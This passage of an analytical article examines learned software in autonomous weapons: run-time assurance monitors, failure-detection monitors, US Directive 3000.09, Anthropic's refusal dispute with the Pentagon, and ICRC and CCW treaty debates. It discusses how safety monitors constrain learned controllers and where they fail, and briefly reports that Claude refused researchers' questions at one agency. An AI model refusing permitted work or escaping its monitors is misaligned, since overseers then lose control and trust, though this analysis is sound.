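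In an October letter to industry, reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They wrote that new systems would not be declared ready on paper. They also promised analytical work with the military services, adding that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", as quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

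This approach has an advantage over buying from a specification because an enemy changes its jammers and camouflage in ways that no specification can list in advance, and a unit that depends on a weapon has good reason to reject one that fails. Hegseth has said that the lesson of Ukraine is the ability to adapt, not the value of any one drone.

But measuring a success rate in combat requires recording every launch, including drones that disappeared, and finding out what each one hit. The second task is hardest behind enemy lines, where a strike on the wrong truck may look like a success in the last frame of video. If contracts depend only on hits, companies will work to increase hits, just as a learned policy improves whatever its reward measures.

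It also matters who evaluates the weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies one joint task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, so the same organisation would evaluate the weapons and deploy them. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own operational test authority, though it isn't clear that this would be more independent.

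The project's schedule is more definite about the organisation than about the tests. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. The milestones she lists concern career fields, legal powers and the choice of a commander. West and Strasiser's October letter did not say when operational testing would start.

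Agincourt could nevertheless produce the comparison that Ukraine's published figures lack. In exercises, the same crews could fly drones with and without learned guidance against the same kinds of target, with the type of drone chosen at random for each flight. Observers could count every launch, both under jamming and without it, and record which object each drone struck.

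## The view that learned parts are acceptable within engineered limits

Even an exercise that recorded every launch would give only an average success rate, but safety engineers also ask what an aircraft can do when its software is wrong. They accept that nobody can check a neural network line by line, but argue that a force can still use one if simpler software that people can check limits what the network does. Similarly, officials who defend review before fielding would let commanders use a weapon with learned software in conditions that others have tested and approved in advance.

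### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance is a separate, simpler safety function that monitors a learned controller and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. The aircraft carries a monitor and a backup controller alongside the learned one. The backup may only be able to climb or circle, which makes it simple enough for engineers to verify by analysis and testing.

Many times a second, the software repeats these steps:

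1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a turn.
2. The monitor predicts the aircraft's position and speed a moment after that action.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup controller, starting from there, could keep the aircraft inside every limit.
4. If it could, the aircraft carries out the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over at once.
5. The learned controller gets control back when the aircraft is well inside the limits again.

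The monitor has to test the backup manoeuvre because an aircraft in a steep dive can be above its minimum height but already unable to pull out. Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup controller can keep the aircraft within its limits from then on. The monitor allows only actions that lead to another recoverable state, so an aircraft that starts in a recoverable state will never break a limit, however bad the learned controller is.

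This proof assumes that the sensor readings are correct, that the monitor predicts the aircraft's movement accurately, and that the backup works. A rudder that jumps between angles, like the one Marquis and Farhood simulated, could make the prediction wrong and the backup ineffective. Engineers add safety margins for small errors, but these can't cover every fault.

### Pulling out of a dive

The best-known example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. It monitors a human pilot instead of a neural network, but works on the same principle. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored elevation map and continually calculates the path of an automatic pull-up. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

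A simplified calculation shows when it must act. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive at angle θ, with speed v and a steady upward acceleration a, loses a height of about

h = (v²/a) × (1 − cos θ).

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 470 metres of height while pulling out with a net acceleration of four times gravity. It loses another 180 metres if it first needs a second to roll level and begin the pull. The system must therefore act at least 650 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.

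If the margin were too large, the system would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose, and they might switch it off. Its designers ranked avoiding harm caused by the system first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third.

The Air Force and the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots. In footage released in 2016, a student loses consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and the system pulls his aircraft out of the dive. Rescues in real emergencies are stronger evidence than simulated ones, but a count of them doesn't show how often the system acted too late or without need. In 2012, NASA flew a version on a small unmanned aircraft with the software running on a smartphone, so the function doesn't need a large computer.

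The X-62A test flights applied the same idea to learned controllers. However, in simulations published in 2022, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues found that RL agents trained with run-time assurance sometimes came to depend on it. If the safeguard prevents every crash in training, the policy may never learn to avoid crashes itself.

### Limits on area, time and target

A monitor can keep a weapon inside a chosen area in the same way. A drone flying at 40 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees needs about 160 metres to turn away from a boundary. If its expected position error is 100 metres, a margin of three times that error adds 300 metres. The margin grows as the drone flies without a map fix, until no part of the area is safely inside the boundary and the drone has to break off.

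This rule works only if the navigation software assigns high uncertainty to unreliable position estimates. It does not do this after a wrong map match, so the monitor may calculate that a drone outside the area is well inside it. An independent source of position would give better protection than a second check on the same camera.

| Limit | What the monitor checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
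| Minimum height | Predicted path against a terrain map | The map or position is wrong |
| Area | Estimated position against a boundary | The software has accepted a wrong map match |
| Duration | A clock | Civilians arrive before time runs out |
| Target type | The detector's label against a list | The label is wrong |
| Operator's consent | A valid approval message | The operator has approved the wrong object |

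Limits on area and time also reduce the number of civilian vehicles that a detector can mistake for targets. The detector in the earlier example finds 90 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones, which gives it a precision of 31 percent in a district where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military. If a commander can draw a smaller area that contains the same 10 military vehicles but only 20 civilian ones, the detector produces 9 correct alerts and 0.4 false ones on average, and its precision rises to 96 percent.

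If another 60 civilian vehicles enter the area each hour, the drone will have encountered 140 after two hours. The expected number of false alerts rises to 2.8, and precision falls to 76 percent. The limits determine how many opportunities the same network has to make a mistake. The limits help only if the commander knows roughly where the civilians are and that information is still correct when the weapon arrives.

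Designers can also make a weapon break off if the detector's score falls or the tracker loses the target for too long. Such rules can also reject valid targets. The checks that Chen and colleagues added to their aircraft classifier also rejected most aircraft of the types it had been trained to recognize.

A drone that breaks off an attack also needs somewhere to go. A reusable drone may be able to return to base, but a one-way drone has to come down with its explosive charge still on board. Its designers must choose an action it can carry out without a radio link or an accurate position, such as flying to an empty area.

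### Why the method doesn't check a target's identity

The monitor can compare height and position with numerical limits, but no sensor measures whether a vehicle belongs to an army. If engineers had a simple, verified rule for distinguishing tanks from combine harvesters, they could use it in place of the detector.

Software can use the drone's height and the camera angle to estimate an object's size, and reject a "tank" that is only two metres long. It can also reject one that moves faster than any tank. These checks are only partial, since a bulldozer could pass both.

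A second neural network could check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes. If the first wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles and the second repeats half of those errors, the combined rate is still 1 percent. Engineers also can't verify the second network the way they can verify a height limit.

Run-time assurance can therefore prevent a drone from attacking outside its permitted area, after its time has expired or without an approval message. These protections are valuable and don't depend on the quality of the network. But a drone that attacks the wrong truck inside the permitted area may still satisfy every limit.

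### Detecting that a policy is about to fail

Some newer research looks for signs of trouble in the learned policy's own behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor for robots that handle objects. The test tasks included closing a box, covering an object and tucking in a chair.

Sentinel detects two kinds of failure. The first is erratic behavior. The robot's policy plans several movements at a time and makes a new plan before finishing the old one, so Sentinel checks whether the overlapping parts of successive plans differ strongly. The second is carrying out the wrong movements smoothly. To catch this, a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, checks whether the task is progressing. In a 2024 paper on Sentinel, Agia, Sinha and colleagues reported that the two detectors together caught 18 percent more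 failures than either did alone.

Engineers can set the alarm level using only successful runs, so the method doesn't need examples of failure, which are scarce for any new machine. If they choose a level that 95 percent of successful runs stay below, about 5 percent of later successes will trigger a false warning, as long as conditions remain similar. This gives no guarantee about how many failures will be missed, and a distribution shift can change both rates.

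Suppose a policy fails on 20 of 1,000 flights, and a monitor detects 90 percent of the failures but also gives false warnings on 5 percent of the successful flights. The monitor would catch 18 failures and overlook 2, but it would also interrupt 49 flights that would have succeeded. A force might reject that trade if the failed flights would only have missed their targets, but it could be well worth accepting if they would have attacked civilians.

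Sentinel's method would be less useful against a recognition error. A drone that has classified a harvester as a tank with high confidence may fly steadily towards it, with no disagreement between its plans. A vision-language model might detect the mistake, but it would itself have to recognise the vehicle within the few seconds of a dive.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy adds institutional limits to the technical ones. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) replaced a 2012 version. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

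Designers must build both kinds so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack, and it expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the department maintains in the directive that an operator "has always been in the loop", but the text of the 2023 version does not support that description.

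The testing rules resemble the engineers' approach. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get new instructions from an operator, and when jamming has cut the link, it can only end the attack. After the software changes, the military must test whether critical safety features have become worse, and it must watch for changes in the environment that require new tests.

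The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong strikes. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence", which may take a very large number of trials if failures are rare. It also specifies that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, and that a weapon doesn't have to reach the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers check the weapon's legality, its risks to people and objects that are not targets, and its test plans or results. The requirement does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, to some operator-supervised defences that attack objects, or to weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

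Terminal guidance towards a truck that an operator has selected therefore needs testing but not senior review. Under the directive, an operator can also select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type of tank. That distinction is hard to apply to the scattered formation in Just Security's example.

Approval covers only the uses that the officials reviewed. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. But the directive also requires developers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct its behaviour. If engineers retrain a network every few weeks, somebody has to decide which updates are substantial.

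The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate rules on testing or human judgment.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the process works. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public can't count approvals, rejections or waivers. A related October report by the Government Accountability Office, described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), gives some reason for concern. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

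Some of the 10 projects were at an early stage, and the survey concerned those principles, not compliance with the directive. But monitoring is essential to both the principles and the directive, because limits set for one environment give much less protection if nobody notices that the environment has changed.

### The order to revise it

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive by 3 September, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum did not specify which provisions should change. Its general policy is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A monitor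 that keeps a weapon inside those conditions would not meet that standard by itself.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host US bases (Gallego, 2026). An adversary might deliberately trigger such an attack to get the host government to close its bases or airspace to US forces. This is a serious problem for engineered limits because an enemy can search for a mistake that the limits still allow.

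Gallego also argued that the 90-day deadline raised doubts about whether the Pentagon had analysed these risks. He asked what safeguards the new directive would contain and for any assessment of whether adversaries planned to exploit such incidents. NOTUS reported the following week that he had not received a reply.

Supporters of revising the directive want different changes. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months and had to account for what adversaries were developing. His point supports frequent updates more clearly than looser rules. CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. That change could bring more systems under review. Just Security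 favours updating the directive's definitions without replacing its whole framework.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that his team wrote it to adapt to new technology. He was not especially worried about a revision because he expected the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions to use force into law. The Senate's annual defence bill would do part of this. As of June, it included a requirement to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, but the full Senate had not yet considered the bill.

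Other Pentagon documents suggest what direction a revision might take. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a targeting doctrine approved in April anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

In September, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not apply to strike drones in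 general. Its approach makes more sense for shooting down an approaching drone, where a delay may leave people undefended, than for searching a public road for trucks.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. No press report of a new directive had appeared by early December 2026, but the Pentagon could have revised it quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine. For learned weapons, the effect of any revision would depend largely on whether a new algorithm or type of target still required a fresh review, and on whether a weapon that could not stay within its commander's limits still had to break off or ask for instructions.

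## The view that learned systems cannot yet be trusted to choose targets

A weapon that never leaves its permitted area can still attack the wrong truck inside it. Some critics therefore want learned software to steer towards targets but not choose them, at least for now, and others would ban some uses permanently. They raise three objections: today's software makes too many mistakes, nobody can predict closely enough what such a weapon will attack, and a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

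### Too many mistakes for now

In tests by Mahin and colleagues, a third of the best detector's truck alerts were wrong even in clear daylight. Aircraft tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that a high confidence score does little to rule out such errors.

Ukraine's reported success rates mainly concern targets that a person had already picked, so the combat record is not enough to dismiss this complaint. There is also a good argument that whoever wants to field the weapon should have to prove it works, because the civilians its mistakes would harm have no say in the decision.

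Supporters reply, as they do for terminal guidance, that the software only has to outperform the pilot it replaces. The principle is sound, but nobody has published a comparison of the two at choosing targets. A careful trial could settle the question for a given weapon and setting, so better evidence could affect this complaint more than any other.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best-known refusal on grounds of reliability came from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

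Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February. He wrote that "frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said that without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet. But he also wrote that they may prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable. His objection was therefore to using fully autonomous weapons now. He gave no error rates to show how far the models fall short.

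The government responded within days. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, and designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's supporters argue that a supplier should not control how the military uses a system it depends on. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company may decline the military's business but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious concern about who decides how the models are used, but it doesn't show that they are reliable enough to choose targets.

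Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two judges to one |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
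| Effect | Permanently blocks one designation | Leaves the other in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its software, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The appeals court accepted a different concern, the Pentagon's fear that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that fear, along with evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Neither case required the judges to decide whether Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon.

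On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

### What the dispute means for a small vision model

Amodei's argument does not fully apply to the detector on a small drone. Claude, a large language model, will attempt almost any task a user describes. It is hard to test because nobody can list all the situations in which it might have to choose a target. A small vision model does one job, so testers can show it thousands of labelled pictures and count its errors. It also cannot refuse an order, so the Pentagon's fear about Claude does not apply to it.

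But a narrow task doesn't make the vision model trustworthy. A model that detects only tanks, trucks and troop carriers can't recognise a surrender or a hospital, though a larger model might. Both kinds of model can fail in unfamiliar conditions, so a buyer needs separate evidence for each. Amodei's warning applies more directly to systems like Scout AI's, in which a large model planned the attack.

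### Why a good average may not be enough

Suppose that a drone searches a district and attacks the first army truck it finds, and that its detector never makes a mistake. Of every 100 army trucks there, 95 are on empty roads and 5 are parked beside a crowded market, where a strike would kill ten civilians. If the drone is equally likely to find any of them, the expected number of civilian deaths per launch is

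0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

A commander might accept that figure for an important truck but would consider ten deaths excessive. At launch, the commander doesn't know which truck the drone will find. Improving the detector wouldn't help, because the detector is already perfect.

Learned software adds its own uncertainty. Nobody can test a network on every scene it might have to process, and an enemy will look for scenes that cause errors. More testing reduces the number of unexpected failures, but testers can't show that none remain.

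The main reply is that commanders have never known exactly what their weapons would hit. The legal test is what they could reasonably expect, and they can make a weapon more predictable by limiting its area and flight time. In the example, the commander could exclude the market, provided the information about where civilians gather was still correct. Evidence can show how widely results vary within a given area, but how much variation to accept is a legal and political judgement.

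### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its latest proposals are in *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for talks in Geneva.

| Weapon or target | ICRC's proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Any autonomous weapon whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires | Prohibit |
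| People | Prohibit |
| Objects that are military only because of their use, purpose or location, such as a bus carrying troops | Exclude as targets |
| Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Allow, with human control and realistic testing |

Distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, is the clearest reason for these rules. Unlike a tank, which remains a military object all day, a bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, so a weapon that recognises the bus correctly could still attack civilians. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons against people wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

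Proportionality, which forbids excessive civilian harm, requires someone to compare the expected harm with the expected military gain. If the user doesn't know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as A News describes, both estimates are uncertain.

Precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off an attack if the facts change. Jamming can leave the decision to call off an attack to software that may not recognise what has changed.

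The ICRC also looks beyond the battlefield. It warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that hunt people.

These limits would prevent militaries from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets. Soldiers on a bus are a lawful target, for example, but the proposed rule would bar autonomous attacks on them to avoid mistaken attacks on buses carrying civilians. The ICRC accepts that its proposal goes further than existing law requires. Better evidence might show that a weapon could tell the two kinds of bus apart, which would weaken the case for this restriction. For weapons that target people, the ICRC's legal argument also depends partly on how well machines perform, but many supporters of a ban have another reason for wanting one.

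### The objection to an accurate machine

Some people would prohibit autonomous weapons even if they attacked only enemy soldiers, never harmed a civilian and always recognised a surrender. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, argued that machines should not have power over life and death because they lack both morality and mortality. A soldier can hesitate or show mercy even when the law allows the shot, but when a weapon fires because its sensor readings match a profile, nobody has considered that particular person. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for this kind of concern.

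The objection also appears in the Anthropic case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Catholic theologians urged the appeals court to rehear the case, claiming that the company's position conforms with Catholic teaching. Amodei left open the possibility of using more reliable systems, so Anthropic's objection is not permanent.

One reply is that saving lives matters more than how people are killed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could behave better than soldiers because they don't act out of fear or anger. If an autonomous weapon spared a hundred civilians whom human soldiers would have killed, banning it for the sake of dignity would be hard to justify to them. The other reply is that artillery crews already kill people they never see, while a human commander remains responsible for the decision to fire.

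The comparison with artillery is only partly convincing, because a gunner decides where and when to strike before firing, while an autonomous weapon can determine both after it is deployed. Land mines are a closer comparison. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same words that the 1997 mine-ban treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. However, many countries accepted the mine ban mainly because mines kill civilians, so their support for it doesn't show that they would also ban a weapon that spared civilians.

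The moral objection also rules out more than the ICRC's proposal does. A drone that chooses and attacks a tank will probably kill the crew, even though its target profile describes only the vehicle. Someone who thinks that machines must never choose whom to kill should object to that attack too, unless aiming at an object makes a moral difference.

Evidence about accuracy can show how many more or fewer people would die under a ban, though it can't refute the claim that such killing is wrong in itself. The difference in deaths matters to anyone who would weigh that wrong against other harms.

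### The experts' text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of governmental experts agreed by consensus on a non-binding text setting out elements of a possible instrument. The elements include a definition, prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described them a week later in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

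The definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. In a United Nations transcript from the last day of talks, in den Bosch explained that a person may choose a particular formation as a "specific group of targets". If the person names only a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which ones to attack, the definition still covers the system. The US directive makes a similar distinction.

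In August, the ICRC urged states to keep a ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, along with requirements for predictability and reliability. Brazil told the September meeting that the final text had dropped its references to predictability and reliability and weakened its prohibitions. Cuba also regretted the removal of ethical considerations. According to in den Bosch, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Critics can build on that requirement, but it doesn't specify how reliable a weapon must be.

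### Why some states say existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for further bans, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). At the meeting, its delegation asked for more work on how that law applies and on when changes to a weapon require a new review.

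Turkey opposes a binding instrument and said the agreed text should not require constant, direct human control. It also wants to protect weapons research and keep source code and training data private. India warned against stigmatising new technology. Singapore supports binding rules as an aspiration but argued that a premature treaty would achieve little if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

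These states are right that autonomous weapons don't escape the law. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a program chose the target. But the general rules don't specify how much testing or control is enough, so each government largely judges its own weapons. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin that some states also see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. A commander who launches a weapon recklessly is clearly responsible, but if a well-tested weapon makes a mistake nobody could have foreseen, a court may have no individual it could fairly punish. The state could still owe compensation.

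The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate binding rules. It gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, according to A News. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. The Geneva group works by consensus, however, so a single state can block a binding protocol. The General Assembly could start separate negotiations without consensus, but it could not make Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty.

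## Does performance in trials carry over to combat?

Governments that want a treaty and those that rely on existing law both expect commanders to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. Their main evidence is often its performance in trials, which helps only if combat is similar enough to the trials. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told The Kyiv Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy would already be feasible, but "massive deployment" was a different challenge.

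### How accuracy can fall when the software stays the same

Suppose that a detector finds 90 percent of vehicles on open ground and 40 percent of those in woodland. If a trial puts nine-tenths of its targets on open ground, the overall result is

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.85.

In a battle where 70 percent of the targets are in woods, the same detector finds

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.55.

This is a simple case of distribution shift. A buyer who had separate figures for open ground and woodland could have predicted the drop in performance. But if the trial left out a condition, such as deep snow, the buyer has no figure to predict from.

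War changes many conditions at once. Armies move into new terrain, and the seasons change as they fight. Shelling strips trees and flattens buildings that stored maps still show. Vehicles burn, lose parts or carry improvised armour, so they no longer look like the ones in the training images. The enemy also adapts to the system it faces. In the example, an enemy who learned of the detector's weakness would move every vehicle into the woods, where the detector would find only 40 percent of them.

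Ukrainian drone crews described several of these problems in 2025. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that trees can confuse AI targeting and that the software can mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. He found it most useful when a target was already burning and easy to see. Other soldiers said it worked best on flat, open ground.

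Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone crews, told the same outlet that AI targeting was most effective against fixed, valuable targets 40 to 120 kilometres away, such as radars. These are opinions from a few people, not counts of hits and misses, but they suggest that a success rate against radars would poorly predict success against trucks in a forest.

### Measured falls in recognition accuracy

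The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 in remarks reported by Defense One. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at a slant. When they gave it images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His figures are round numbers from a talk, and the Air Force did not publish the test.

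Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses vision models to find objects in images from drones and satellites. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. The soldiers probably did worse in snow too, but Bloomberg gave no figure for them, so it isn't clear how much the gap widened.

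Both systems are old for this field, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models. But newer detectors still lose accuracy when conditions change. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, even the best-calibrated detectors were less accurate at night. No army is known to have published a similar measurement for a detector it now uses in combat.

### When the enemy causes the change

A network learns the visual patterns that best separate the classes in its training pictures, and a person may rely on different ones. Changing an object's appearance can therefore make a detector miss or mislabel it when a person would still recognise it. People in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, have started disguising propane tanks because they believe Russian drones look for them. There are no published figures on whether this works.

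Spoofing sends a drone's satellite receiver false signals, whereas jamming blocks the real ones. The spoofed receiver reports a position that looks normal but is wrong. A learned policy may then work as its developers intended but fly the drone as if it were at the false position.

Training a drone's policy to withstand one kind of interference can apparently leave it worse off against another. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) simulated a drone that had to reach its destination without hitting other aircraft while receiving false positions of a kind it had not met in training. They compared their own method with policies that earlier methods had trained to withstand disturbances. Under one form of spoofing, the best of those earlier policies completed only 20 to 24 percent of its missions,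 and an ordinary policy with no such training did better.

The policy trained with the new method completed 99 to 100 percent of its missions. It had practised with gradually stronger disturbances while the training program tracked a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is a network's estimate of the total future reward from the current state, r is the reward for the latest step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the estimate for the next state. The error δ measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the network's estimate. At each stage, training kept the pattern of these errors close to the pattern in the previous stage.

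Panda and colleagues also proved that if the errors under a new attack stay close to those in the last stage of training, performance can fall only by a limited amount. But nobody can check that condition before meeting the attack, and an enemy has good reason to look for attacks that violate it. The simulated drone also got other aircraft's positions from their radio broadcasts, which enemy aircraft wouldn't provide.

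Software that relies on an opponent's habits can fail when those habits change. Euromaidan Press gives the example of an interceptor that is trained on how Russian drones usually fly and might miss if they began to swerve. By mid-2025, Russia had started training one of its drones to dodge interceptors, according to a Ukrainian expert cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

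### The Lancet and the problem of moving targets

Russia introduced automatic lock-on with the Lancet-3 strike drone in the second half of 2023. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the function had faults over the following months. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them attacking camouflaged targets.

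The manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has since upgraded the Lancet. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, it appears to have retrained the recognition networks on larger and better sets of images, and it reports strikes on fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage doubted that software had steered the final approach, because the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. A Lancet operator, however, described an AI feature that takes over near the target. Video of a hit or a miss therefore doesn't establish whether software was steering.

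Ukrainian systems also had trouble with moving targets. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the technology worked "mediocrely" on small front-line drones. The manufacturer said these drones struggled to follow moving targets and their cameras couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres. A pilot from the 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it didn't cope well with vehicles on uneven ground.

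Performance has improved since then, at least on the test range. Six of the seven products in the Ukrainian defence ministry's 2026 trial passed a test against a moving vehicle, locking on from at least 500 metres. Better cameras may explain part of the improvement. The ministry didn't say whether the test included trees or rough ground.

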